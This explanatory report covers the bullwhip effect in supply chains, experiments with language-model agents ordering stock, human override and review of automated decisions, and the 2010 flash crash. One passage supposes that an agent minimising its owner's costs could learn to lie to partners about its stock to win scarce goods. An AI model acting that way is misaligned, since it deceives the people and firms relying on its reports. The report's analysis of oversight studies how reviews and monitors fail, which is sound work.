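Sharing sales figures cuts the factory's minimum by more than half but still leaves its orders over nine times as variable as customer demand. The benefit is probably larger than the table shows. In the simplest case, with no safety stock, the factory's exact figure without sharing is about 38, because the orders reaching each tier already swing in a pattern that the tier's own moving average exaggerates.

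Averaging demand over ten weeks instead of five would also lower the ratio for a single company from 2.12 to 1.48, but the company would take longer to notice a lasting change in demand. The formula allows negative orders, as if companies could return unwanted goods for free, so it shows what drives the swings better than it predicts their exact size.

A company following this rule places the same orders every time it sees the same demand, but an agent built on a language model may order differently from one time to the next.

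### AI agents in all four seats

The most detailed evidence comes from a 2026 experiment with a simulation called the GenAI Beer Game. A language model played each of the four positions. Every week it received a short text listing its costs, delays, stock, backlog, latest delivery and latest incoming order, and replied with the number of cases to buy. Nobody could override the order, although human planners often do so in real companies.

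The researchers compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students, who played in teams of four to eight. The table shows average costs over 20 weeks, first with no help and then with live data on customer demand and a spending limit.

| Player | Cost with no help | Cost with demand data and a budget limit |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams | $3,207 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | $2,142 | $1,596 |
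| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | $2,080 | $1,063 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | $728 | $652 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | $7,093 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | $11,743 | Not reported |

Qwen with both additions had the lowest costs, 80% below the average student team's. The paper's main text identifies the model as Qwen-3 4B, but its appendix lists the same figures under an older model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. Either way, it is a very small model that did much better than larger ones. The two models at the bottom of the table belong to an earlier generation, and without help their costs were two to four times as high as the students'.

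Comparing the agents with the student average makes them look better than comparing them with a typical team would. A few teams had very high costs, which raised the average, while the median team spent $1,735. Seven of the eleven teams beat GPT-5 mini's average without help. Qwen's advantage is more convincing, since its best average of $652 was lower than the best student team's $696. Students are also not professional buyers, and the experiment did not test the simple stock formulas that companies have used for decades, which might have been harder to beat.

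### The same game thirty times

Because an average can hide occasional very costly runs, the researchers also had each of three models play a 25-week game 30 times with identical customers, instructions and starting stock. GPT-5 mini's average cost was $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644, more than twice as much. Llama 4 Maverick averaged $4,026 with a worst run of $8,912, and Qwen-3 4B averaged $1,585 with a worst run of $2,847.

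The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 45% for GPT-5 mini, 52% for Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Qwen-3 4B. Companies care about tail risk, the chance of rare outcomes far worse than usual, as well as the average.

The student teams were no more consistent than GPT-5 mini. Costs across eleven teams' 20-week games had a coefficient of variation of about 90%, excluding a twelfth team that the researchers dropped as an anomaly after its costs reached $208,920. But the teams consisted of different people, and a manager can learn which buyers are careful. All 30 GPT-5 mini runs used the same model in the same situation, so a good result in one run gave little assurance about the next.

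The researchers named the pattern they found "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect compares the swings in two neighbours' orders during a single game:

variance of tier k's orders from week to week ÷ variance of tier k−1's orders from week to week

A ratio above 1 means that the swings grow on their way upstream. Agent bullwhip compares many runs of the same game in a single week:

variance of tier k's order in week t across runs ÷ variance of tier k−1's order in week t across runs

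Suppose that in week 15 of three identical games, the retailer orders 8, 8 and 9 cases while the factory orders 0, 12 and 60. Someone who knew everything about the customers could predict the retailer's order quite well but would have little idea what the factory would order. The definition also covers variation that grows over time, when one company's orders differ more between runs in week 16 than in week 15.

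In the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed from run to run, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also grew over the weeks, because an unusual order in week 3 changes the stock and backlog that the agents respond to in week 6.

Some of the variation in real orders comes from customers and some from the agents. A standard formula, the law of total variance, separates the two:

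Var(q) = Var_D(E[q | D]) + E_D[Var(q | D)]

Here q is a company's order in a given week and D is the whole sequence of customer demand. The first term is the variation that customers cause, measured by how much the average order differs from one demand sequence to another. The second is the variation that remains between runs when demand stays the same, which is zero with a fixed ordering rule. The researchers call the upstream growth of the first term "demand bullwhip" and that of the second "decision bullwhip".

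To isolate it, they kept customer demand at four cases every week. The first term was then zero, so any differences between runs had to come from the agents. Orders still differed between runs, only slightly at the retailer but more upstream and later in the game.

Their mathematical model helps explain why small differences matter. Each company sets a target for its stock with a small random error. An error that adds one case to this week's order takes one off next week's, so it disturbs the orders twice. The next company's forecast then amplifies both disturbances, and that company adds errors of its own. If each company's own error has a variance of 1, then in a chain with a two-week lead time and a slow-moving forecast that gives the latest week a weight of 10%, the minimum variance of orders is 2 for the retailer and about 21 for the factory.

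This model assumes that the companies' errors are independent, which may not be true of four copies of one language model. But the differences also grew in the experiments, which don't depend on that assumption.

### What made the agents steadier

The researchers tried several remedies on Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game.

| Remedy | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Coefficient of variation | What it requires from other companies |
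|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% | Nothing |
| Budget limit | 22% lower | 45% lower | 12% | An estimate of final customer demand |
| Majority vote over 10 or 100 answers | Not reported | Extreme orders remained | Not reported; large differences remained | Nothing |
| Separate training for each company | Higher than with no training | Extreme orders remained | Not reported; large differences remained | Nothing |
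| Joint training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% | Costs and experience from all four companies |

The budget limit was the simplest remedy that worked. It capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, so an agent could no longer respond to a temporary shortage with an enormous order. In the 20-week games, it lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen, which had already ordered sensibly without it.

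Each company could enforce such a limit on its own agent, but choosing the right number is harder. The experiment tied the limit to the final customers' demand, which the researchers already knew. This kept the limit from multiplying up the chain, as caps based on each company's own customer can. A real factory three steps away from the final customers would have to estimate their demand or ask for the figure. If the estimate is too low, the agent can't respond to a real surge in demand, and if it is too high, the limit gives no protection.

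Sharing customer demand also helped. The researchers added an "orchestrator", an agent that could see the whole chain and passed on selected information without making any decisions. When it shared the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 7% for Qwen and 38% for GPT-4o mini. The retailer could also share this information without an orchestrator by publishing its own sales.

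Giving the agents more information sometimes made them perform worse. When the orchestrator added five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the newer models did worse than with the current figure alone. Telling agents about stock levels or goods in transit helped little and often made the swings larger. A company therefore can't assume that information useful to a human planner will also help its agent.

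The wording of the goal also affected costs. When the researchers asked the agents to minimise a weighted average of storage and backlog costs instead of "total costs", costs fell by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini. The paper describes the effect on newer models as negligible, but in its appendix, costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen and fell by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick. The agents in the pricing experiments were similarly sensitive to wording.

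Majority voting was the most surprising failure. The researchers asked the model for 10 answers to each ordering decision, then for 100, and used the most common one. This did not remove most of the differences between runs, as it should have if they came only from the model's random choice of words. Using the median answer gave similar results. The researchers think the model lacks a stable ordering policy and makes systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or neglecting goods already on the way, so more answers repeat the same poor reasoning.

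That explains why the orders stayed bad, but it doesn't explain as well why they still varied, since a consistent mistake should lead to the same bad result every time. The mathematical model may explain the rest. Voting reduces random differences without eliminating them, and the chain amplifies whatever remains. For example, when two answers are almost equally common, even a vote of 100 can go either way.

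Training worked much better, but only when the four companies' agents learned together. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model play a group of games under the same conditions and compares their costs. It then adjusts the model to favor decisions that led to lower costs than in the rest of the group. Games played from all four positions trained one shared model. Afterwards, a separate copy ran at each company, with access only to that company's information.

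After training, the average cost fell by 40%, and the worst run cost less than the untrained model's average. No order exceeded 100 cases even without a budget limit, and adding one brought only a small further gain. The researchers trained the model on randomly generated demand and tested it on the standard pattern of four and then eight cases, so it had not memorised the test.

Training a separate model for each company on that company's own costs gave worse results than no training at all. The paper's best results also came from rewarding each agent for its own company's later costs, although the paper often presents this as rewarding agents for the performance of the whole chain. Joint training added a single model that had learned from all four positions, so the agent at the factory had in effect also played the retailer.

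Joint training is thus the remedy that most clearly needs someone who can see all the companies, though only during training. The training games were simulations, so a software vendor could perhaps fill that role without any company's private records. The vendor would need a realistic simulation of the chain, and all four companies would have to agree to use its model.

### Agents that deal only with their neighbours

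Companies are more likely to exchange information with a direct supplier or customer than with the whole chain. Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of exchange in *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain*. They put Google's Gemini 1.5 models in charge of three companies in a row and let each agent communicate only with its immediate neighbours.

In one version, a company told its supplier about its situation before the supplier decided what to order. In another, the two agents negotiated. Each proposed an order based on a simple calculation, and they then had three rounds to agree on an amount between the two proposals. They usually settled near the middle. The downstream agent, which opened the conversation, tended to hold its position, and the upstream agent tended to give way.

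With the smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, sharing information cut total costs by 92.8% compared with agents that worked alone. Adding a tool that forecast demand cut the remaining cost by 67.9%, and negotiation cut what was left by 50.7%. These reductions are large partly because the agents working alone did very poorly, worse than a basic rule that restocks to 100 cases whenever stock falls below 60. The forecasting tool without any language model is a better comparison, and negotiation beat that too, with both the smaller and the larger model.

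Jannelli and colleagues also report that communication reduced the bullwhip effect to a negligible level, but this depends on an odd measure. The formula, as written in the paper, multiplies together the coefficients of variation of the three companies' orders, and a result below 1 counts as negligible. If the coefficients were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the swings would double at every step, yet the product would be only 0.064. The measure can show that orders became steadier overall, but not that the swings stopped growing upstream.

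The experiment can't show whether the agents were reliable either, because the researchers set the models to give nearly the same answer every time and avoided random elements, partly to save money. Negotiation between neighbours may be an inexpensive substitute for a view of the whole chain, but these results don't show how often it would go badly wrong. Jannelli and colleagues conclude that a person still needs to be involved.

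*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026; a shorter version was presented at the AAMAS conference on software agents) came closer to modelling separate companies with their own interests, because each of the four agents had to minimise its own costs, not the team's. The researchers ran every setup 32 times, each time for 20 simulated weeks, with customers buying a random number of cases between zero and eight. They used two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two stronger ones, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.

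Orders swung more widely upstream in every setup, even when all four agents were strong. The agents also made the mistake that Sterman had found in people. They cut their orders less for a case already on its way than for a case in the storeroom, whereas a careful buyer would cut them by the same amount for either.

In a chain of four weak agents, replacing the one at the wholesaler, distributor or factory with a stronger model lowered that company's costs but raised the chain's total cost. The stronger agent still saw only its neighbour's distorted orders, and it was better at protecting its own company from them at the others' expense. Upgrading the retailer, which sees real customer demand, did not cause this problem. A manager at the wholesaler would have judged the upgrade a success, and the wholesaler's own accounts would not have shown the harm to the chain.

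Sharing information removed this conflict. When every agent could see the stock and backlog at all the other companies, orders became steadier in every setup, and the lowest total cost came from combining full sharing with four strong agents. Typical order variance fell from 18.7 to 11.1 with DeepSeek-V3 but only from 23.1 to 20.7 with GPT-4.1. Even with full sharing, orders still varied more than customer demand, which had a variance of 6.7.

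This seems to contradict the GenAI Beer Game, where information about stock often made things worse. The two experiments used different models, demand patterns and measures, so their results may disagree less than they seem to. *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, another study of AI agents managing inventory, found that the benefit of sharing information can depend on an agent's attitude to risk. Sharing substantially reduced amplification among agents instructed to be risk-averse. Evidence from people is also mixed. When Croson and Donohue's experiment was repeated at two American universities, sharing stock information made orders significantly steadier at one but not at the other.

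Jiang and colleagues tested full data sharing, which is more than most companies would accept. Jannelli and colleagues tested sharing between neighbours, but without the repeated runs that could reveal rare failures. Neither experiment tested a supply chain in which some partners share their data, some refuse, and the agents differ in ability, which is perhaps the case real companies are most likely to face.

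### What the game leaves out about rival companies

The game has no prices, so players can't gain from a neighbour's weakness as real companies can. A real wholesaler may order more because coffee is cheap this week, or hide a shortage because its supplier would charge more. Even in the study by Jiang and colleagues, where each agent looked after its own costs, agents could choose only how much to order.

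Each player also has exactly one supplier and one customer. Retailers never compete for the same beer, so nobody has a reason to exaggerate an order in a shortage, which is one of the four causes Lee et al. describe. Nor can a retailer respond to a late delivery by placing a duplicate order with a second wholesaler, as happened in the coffee example. But real companies can turn to another supplier when the first one fails, which might prevent some of the panic the game produces.

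The experiments in which players shared information also assumed that the information was true. Players with a common score have no reason to lie to each other about their stock, but a company might lie to get a larger share of scarce goods. An agent told to minimise its owner's costs could learn to do the same. Monitoring across companies might then need to check the figures as well as pass them on.

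Rivals would also have to agree on who pays for stability. A remedy that lowers total cost may still raise one member's costs, for example if the distributor has to hold more stock so that the factory can run smoothly. A student team would accept this because it is scored only on total cost, but a real distributor would want compensation, which the agents in these experiments had no way to offer.

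## What happens when people override automated ordering

No one overrode the agents' decisions in the beer game experiments. A person at each company could in principle catch the most extreme orders before they reach the next tier. Researchers began measuring how well people override automated decisions long before language models, mostly with simpler tools that forecast demand or recommend which products to stock.

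### Car parts that buyers refused to drop

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software recommended removing slow-selling products from particular stores, based on local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history, but it didn't place orders. The buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations and kept the products on the shelf.

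To test whether the buyers' overrides helped, the retailer followed them in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Overall, the overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

The buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23% on parts that had only recently come onto the market, but lost money on established and declining parts, which made up most of the range. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports the researchers' explanation that the software had no sales history for a new part, while the buyers could ask the manufacturer. Dealers repair cars that are under warranty, so the manufacturers who supply them learn early which parts fail. Buyers learned this by talking to the manufacturers, sometimes over a drink.

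The buyers were useful, then, because of the information they got from talking to people at other companies. A retailer whose buyers only approve orders on a screen may lose those conversations, especially if the manufacturer has also replaced its sales staff with an agent.

### Adjusted forecasts

Many companies also let planners adjust the demand forecasts on which orders depend. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with what customers bought. In three of the companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Planners were also worse at raising forecasts than at lowering them.

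An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the details for three manufacturers and a retailer.

| | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that planners changed | 61% to 92% | 8% and 14% (two product groups) |
| Upward changes in the wrong direction | 34% | 51% |
| Median error before and after an upward change | 20.2%, then 17.6% | 21.2%, then 43.2% |
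| Downward changes in the wrong direction | 28% | 21% |
| Median error before and after a downward change | 20.7%, then 15.7% | 25.0%, then 20.9% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they doubled its typical error and got the direction right only about half the time. An inflated forecast leads to an inflated order, so a human correction can start the kind of swing it was supposed to prevent.

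Small changes probably do harm because people make them without a specific reason. A planner might make a large change because a promotion is coming, but a small one just because they dislike the look of a number. The working paper cites laboratory research in which people adjusted forecasts even when they had no extra information, and kept doing so after a display showed that the adjustments were costing them money.

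In a field experiment in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), shop managers put off orders that the automated system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. They may have had reasons to override it, since *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010) points out that a manager's incentives can differ from the system's aim of minimising cost.

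A heavy workload can make overriding more common. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, studied managers at the fashion chain Zara who received software recommendations for clearance prices. According to IESE Business School, most were more likely to override the software when they had too many recommendations to check. Clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions led the most frequent overriders to follow the software's advice more closely.

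### People supervising AI agents

The newer agents can at least explain their recommendations in words. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants each played three games in which they managed the stock of a single product, with a different kind of help in each game. The researchers scored the results by profit.

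| Who made the decisions | Average score |
|---|---|
| A standard stock formula | 0.376 |
| A person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| An AI agent advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| The AI agent, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person advised by the AI agent | 0.534 |

People who made every decision with the agent's advice did better than the agent alone. They could step in when its reasoning failed, for example when it failed to detect that a shipment had been lost. Occasional guidance brought no such gain, and the drop from 0.482 to 0.464 is within the margin of error. The first result is encouraging for human review, but the participants had only one product to manage and had time to read the agent's reasoning, unlike a planner with 10,000 products.

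Field evidence on people supervising purchasing agents is scarce. The closest recent experiment took place in customer service at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 17 days in August 2024, when 302 workers supervised an AI agent that answered routine queries and 345 worked without it. A person took over in 65% of the 11,069 chats that the agent handled.

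The outcome depended on when and why the person stepped in. When monitoring software found that a question was beyond the agent's ability, the worker who took over did as well as a colleague who had handled a similar chat from the start, although the chat took 19% longer. When the software instead detected a frustrated customer, the chat took 41% longer, the customer's rating was 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and repeat contacts about the same problem rose by six percentage points. These takeovers tended to come late in the chat, and the workers put less effort into them, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions, perhaps because they saw little chance of success.

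Workers who took over on their own initiative did so earlier, and ratings then fell by 0.52 points. The comparison is imperfect because customers who became frustrated may have had harder problems to begin with. But timing matters for orders too, since cancelling a coffee order costs little before the wholesaler has packed it and much more once the truck has left.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

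In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which is usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have become inexperienced by the time it fails. Bainbridge describes how inexperienced operators overcorrect, so the process swings around its target instead of settling. The retailer in the beer game made the same mistake when it kept reordering during a shortage, and a buyer who hasn't placed an order by hand for two years might well repeat it. The first generation of supervisors can draw on what they learned before automation, but their successors never had that practice.

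Taking over also requires knowing the current situation. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A buyer who takes over from an agent needs to know what is in transit, which suppliers are late and what the agent has already promised them. A buyer who has to act at once will decide without most of this information.

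People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

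Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to check decisions that a computer makes faster, and from more information, than a person could. The supervisor can't verify each one and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear why human judgement should decide when the two disagree.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or to assume that all is well because no alarm has sounded, without checking enough. The studies of shops and warehouses seem to show the opposite, since the car-parts buyers rejected most of what their software proposed. Both errors may come from a habit of taking the easy option. An overloaded Zara manager could take it by ignoring a recommendation and leaving the price alone. If an agent's orders go out unless someone objects, the easy option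 is to let them go. According to Bainbridge, people also stop watching a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

Her argument draws mainly on process control, and purchasing usually allows more time to respond. A chemical reactor can go out of control in seconds, but a buyer can often leave an odd order for a few hours. Participants in the classroom experiment also remained quite good at spotting the agent's mistakes, but they were making every decision themselves, and automation takes away that kind of practice.

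### Five harmful orders in 50,000

Suppose a retailer's agents place 50,000 orders a day and five of them would do serious harm. At three minutes each, checking every order would take 2,500 hours, a day's work for more than 300 people. The retailer therefore uses a filter that catches 80% of the harmful orders and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

harmful orders flagged = 0.80 × 5 = 4

harmless orders flagged = 0.01 × 49,995 ≈ 500

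review time = 504 × 3 minutes ≈ 25 hours

Three full-time reviewers could almost keep up with the flagged orders. But only one in 126 flagged orders is harmful, so a reviewer who approved them all without reading them would be right more than 99% of the time. The fifth harmful order is not flagged, so no reviewer sees it.

Reviewers would also stop some harmless orders. If they cancelled 5% of the harmless orders they reviewed, they would block 25 of them a day while stopping at most four harmful ones. The review would be worthwhile only if a harmful order costs at least six times as much as a wrongly cancelled one.

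If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless orders instead of 1%, reviewers would have 54 flags a day and could check them in under three hours. About one in 14 flags would be correct, which is probably often enough to keep reviewers reading them. However, the retailer can tune a filter this finely only for problems it has seen before, and the rarest failures may not look like any of them.

Reviewers also need something to check an order against. Gael De Martelaere, chief procurement officer at the chemicals manufacturer Hexion, told TechTarget that AI tools increasingly produce the data that other AI decisions rely on. He asked how anyone could then trust the output and said he had no answer. A reviewer who compares an agent's order with a forecast from the same software may miss an error that affects both.

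### Sensible orders that add up to a shortage

Even perfect attention to each order might not be enough. Suppose 20 shops buy coffee from one wholesaler, which can supply 1,000 cases a week. Each shop normally orders 40, so the total is 800. After news of a port strike, each shop's agent proposes 60 cases to be safe, which raises the total to 1,200, more than the wholesaler can supply.

A reviewer at one of the shops checks the proposal. The strike is real, the shop has the money and space for the coffee, and coffee keeps for months, so approving the order is reasonable. But the reviewers at the other 19 shops approve theirs too, and the wholesaler receives orders for 1,200 cases. It can fill only 83% of each order. The agents now have evidence of a shortage and may order even more next week, although 1,000 cases would have been plenty for the shops' customers.

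A more cautious reviewer would only have hurt their own shop. If one shop had kept to its usual 40 cases while the others ordered 60, the wholesaler would have filled about 85% of each order. The cautious shop would have received 34 cases, fewer than its customers buy in a week, and the others would have received 51 each. A reviewer could not have told from one shop's records that the orders were causing the shortage, and one who guessed it would still have had good reason to approve the larger order.

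*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) uses a model to test human checks on a problem mentioned earlier, in which a platform and its sellers both exploit customers' shopping agents. Without human checks, the platform and sellers together raised the harm to customers by 37.1%. When customers ignored the agent half the time and picked the best product themselves, the increase was still 15.1%. When customers checked 10% to 20% of purchases, which the paper describes as realistic, they removed only 9% to 20% of the harm.

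The model makes the generous assumption that customers who check always find the best product, but it also assumes that they check at random. A reviewer who knew which purchases were suspicious could do better, but that would take information about the platform and the sellers that a single customer doesn't have.

### Measuring how much an agent decides alone

A company that wants to keep people involved needs a way to check whether they still are. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* proposes a score based on how an agent shares its tasks with people or other systems. Its framework has three dimensions, which are delegation, consultation and collaboration. In delegation, someone hands a task to the agent, which completes it within set boundaries. In consultation, the agent asks for information or approval before it continues. In collaboration, the agent plans or carries out the task with someone.

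The score uses two rates:

initiative rate = tasks the agent created for itself ÷ all tasks

consultation rate = tasks on which the agent consulted someone ÷ all tasks

autonomy score = w × initiative rate + (1 − w) × (1 − consultation rate)

The company chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1. If an agent has ten tasks, created six of them itself and consulted someone on two, its initiative rate is 0.6 and its consultation rate 0.2. With equal weights, it scores 0.7. Collaboration doesn't affect the score yet.

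The researchers tried the score in a ten-week version of the beer game. They gave the agent at one tier instructions ranging from "the user should be in charge" to complete independence, and kept the other three agents at a middle setting. They repeated this for each tier, running 240 games in total.

Higher autonomy went with lower costs upstream and higher costs downstream. As the autonomy score rose from 0 to 1, fitted costs fell by €211 for the distributor and €196 for the factory, but rose by €60 for the wholesaler and €68 for the retailer. The researchers suggest that companies far from the customer gain more from an agent that plans for itself because they face more uncertainty, while those close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight.

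The evidence for this is weak. Only the distributor's and the retailer's trends were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for testing four tiers, although a combined analysis found the same pattern. The agents also played badly, with the retailer meeting just 29% of demand on average against a target of 95%. No people took part, and the "user" the agents consulted was a line of code that approved every request. The experiment therefore shows only how agents behave under different instructions, not whether human oversight helps.

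However, it reveals a flaw in the autonomy score as a measure of control, because each of those automatic approvals counted as a consultation and lowered the score. A company whose reviewer clicks "approve" all day would appear to supervise its ordering closely. The score is more useful for tracking change over time. If an agent consulted someone on 20% of its orders in January and 5% in June, its manager would want to know why.

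### Approving, handling exceptions and setting limits

A person who approves each action stays in practice, can notice things that no filter looks for, and can use what a supplier said on the phone. Evidence from the classroom experiment and the new car parts supports this arrangement. Approving each action is far too slow for 50,000 orders a day, so it suits decisions that are few, large and unusual, such as choosing a supplier or stocking a new product. It also leaves a clear record for companies with a legal duty of human oversight, though a recorded approval doesn't prove that anyone thought about the decision.

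Handling only exceptions appeals to large companies because it reduces the work from 50,000 orders to about 500. The reviewers depend on the filter to flag the right cases early enough, and the Taobao experiment shows how harmful a late handover can be. They also no longer make the routine decisions that could have kept up their skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A retailer could similarly have its buyers decide 50 ordinary orders a day without seeing the agent's answer, which would take two and a half hours in total. If it then followed the buyer in a random half of these cases and the agent in the rest, it would also learn whether the buyers or the agent order better.

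Planting fake harmful orders to keep reviewers alert is riskier. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system.

Limits set in advance work at any hour without anyone watching. People can choose them without time pressure and test them on past data. The budget limit in the beer game nearly halved the cost of the worst run. But someone still has to deal with the orders that a limit blocks and revise the limit as the business changes. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds needed an automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

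A company can combine these arrangements by capping all orders, having a reviewer check those that exceed the cap, and having a buyer personally approve new suppliers. None of this would have helped the 20 shops, because each order for 60 cases was within any sensible cap and a filter at one shop would not have flagged it.

Bainbridge advises automatically shutting down processes that are simple and cheap to stop. A single shop would probably lose little money by pausing its agent for a day. If all 20 shops paused theirs on the same day, orders to the wholesaler would fall from 1,200 cases to none, and the wholesaler's own agent would have to interpret the change.

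## The 2010 flash crash and the monitoring built after it

Something similar to the example of the 20 shops has already happened in share trading. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Many firms' automated systems had reacted to each other, and no firm had planned the combined result, now known as the flash crash. That September, staff at the two federal regulators involved, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a detailed reconstruction, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010).

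### One large sale and a simple rule

The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Bad news about European government debt had unsettled traders, and by 2:30 p.m. standing offers to buy the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the regulators' summary, also quotes a New York Times article identifying the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial.

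Each minute, the company's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours, when it sold partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long.

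| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000; the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard stops E-Mini trading |
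| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and starts to rise |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Hundreds of individual shares and funds collapse, then mostly recover |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| After the close | The exchanges cancel more than 20,000 trades |

The program's rule was reasonable as long as heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the trading came from high-frequency trading firms passing the same contracts back and forth, and the program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

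A simple model shows how this can get out of hand. Let B be the number of contracts that other traders would exchange in a minute anyway, and suppose that every contract the program sells leads to k further trades among the fast firms. Then:

volume this minute = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × volume last minute

Volume settles at about 1.1 times B if k is 0 and 1.8 times B if k is 4. Once k exceeds about 10, volume grows every minute, so the program keeps selling faster even though no new buyers have arrived. The factory in the coffee example had a similar problem when its software counted a duplicate order as new demand.

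The exchange broke this loop with a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. This one monitored stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down enough to trigger the next stop order. If such a cascade was about to move the E-Mini by more than six index points, the rule paused trading. When it paused trading that day, the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to testimony by Duffy (2010), the exchange's chairman.

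For the next five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the new starting price. The regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that more buyers appeared. The pause was apparently long enough for trading programs to respond, though too short for a person to work out what was going on.

### Shares at a penny and at $100,000

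The pause applied only to the E-Mini, and at about 2:45 a second crisis began in individual shares. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had systems that stopped automatically when prices moved too far. Their staff then had time to assess the situation and decide whether to resume. They didn't know whether the prices they saw were real, or whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. A significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

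Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, described the interviews with these firms in a speech that October, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010). He concluded that the firms' separate pauses had caused trouble because they did not all start at the same time or work in the same way. He was struck by Procter & Gamble, whose shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Nobody in the entire market, he observed, had come up with $25 million to buy them at the 23% discount. The price rose by more than a quarter in the following five minutes.

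Some shares traded at a penny or at $100,000. Market makers had to quote both buying and selling prices at all times, so those that wanted to stay out quoted prices at which they expected nobody to trade. Once the serious buyers had gone, an order to sell at any price could be matched with an offer to buy at one cent.

More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 still changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, agreed to cancel every trade at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The prospect of cancellations had given firms another reason to withdraw from the market during the crash. If a firm bought a share at $10 that had stood at $40 before the crash, and resold it at $30, the purchase would be cancelled because it was 75% below the earlier price. The sale, only 25% below, would stand, so the firm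 would owe a share it no longer had.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, disputed that the fund's sale was to blame, noting that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is weak evidence, since the program was designed to trade at about 9% of volume. It is better to compare the sale with how much the other traders were willing to hold.

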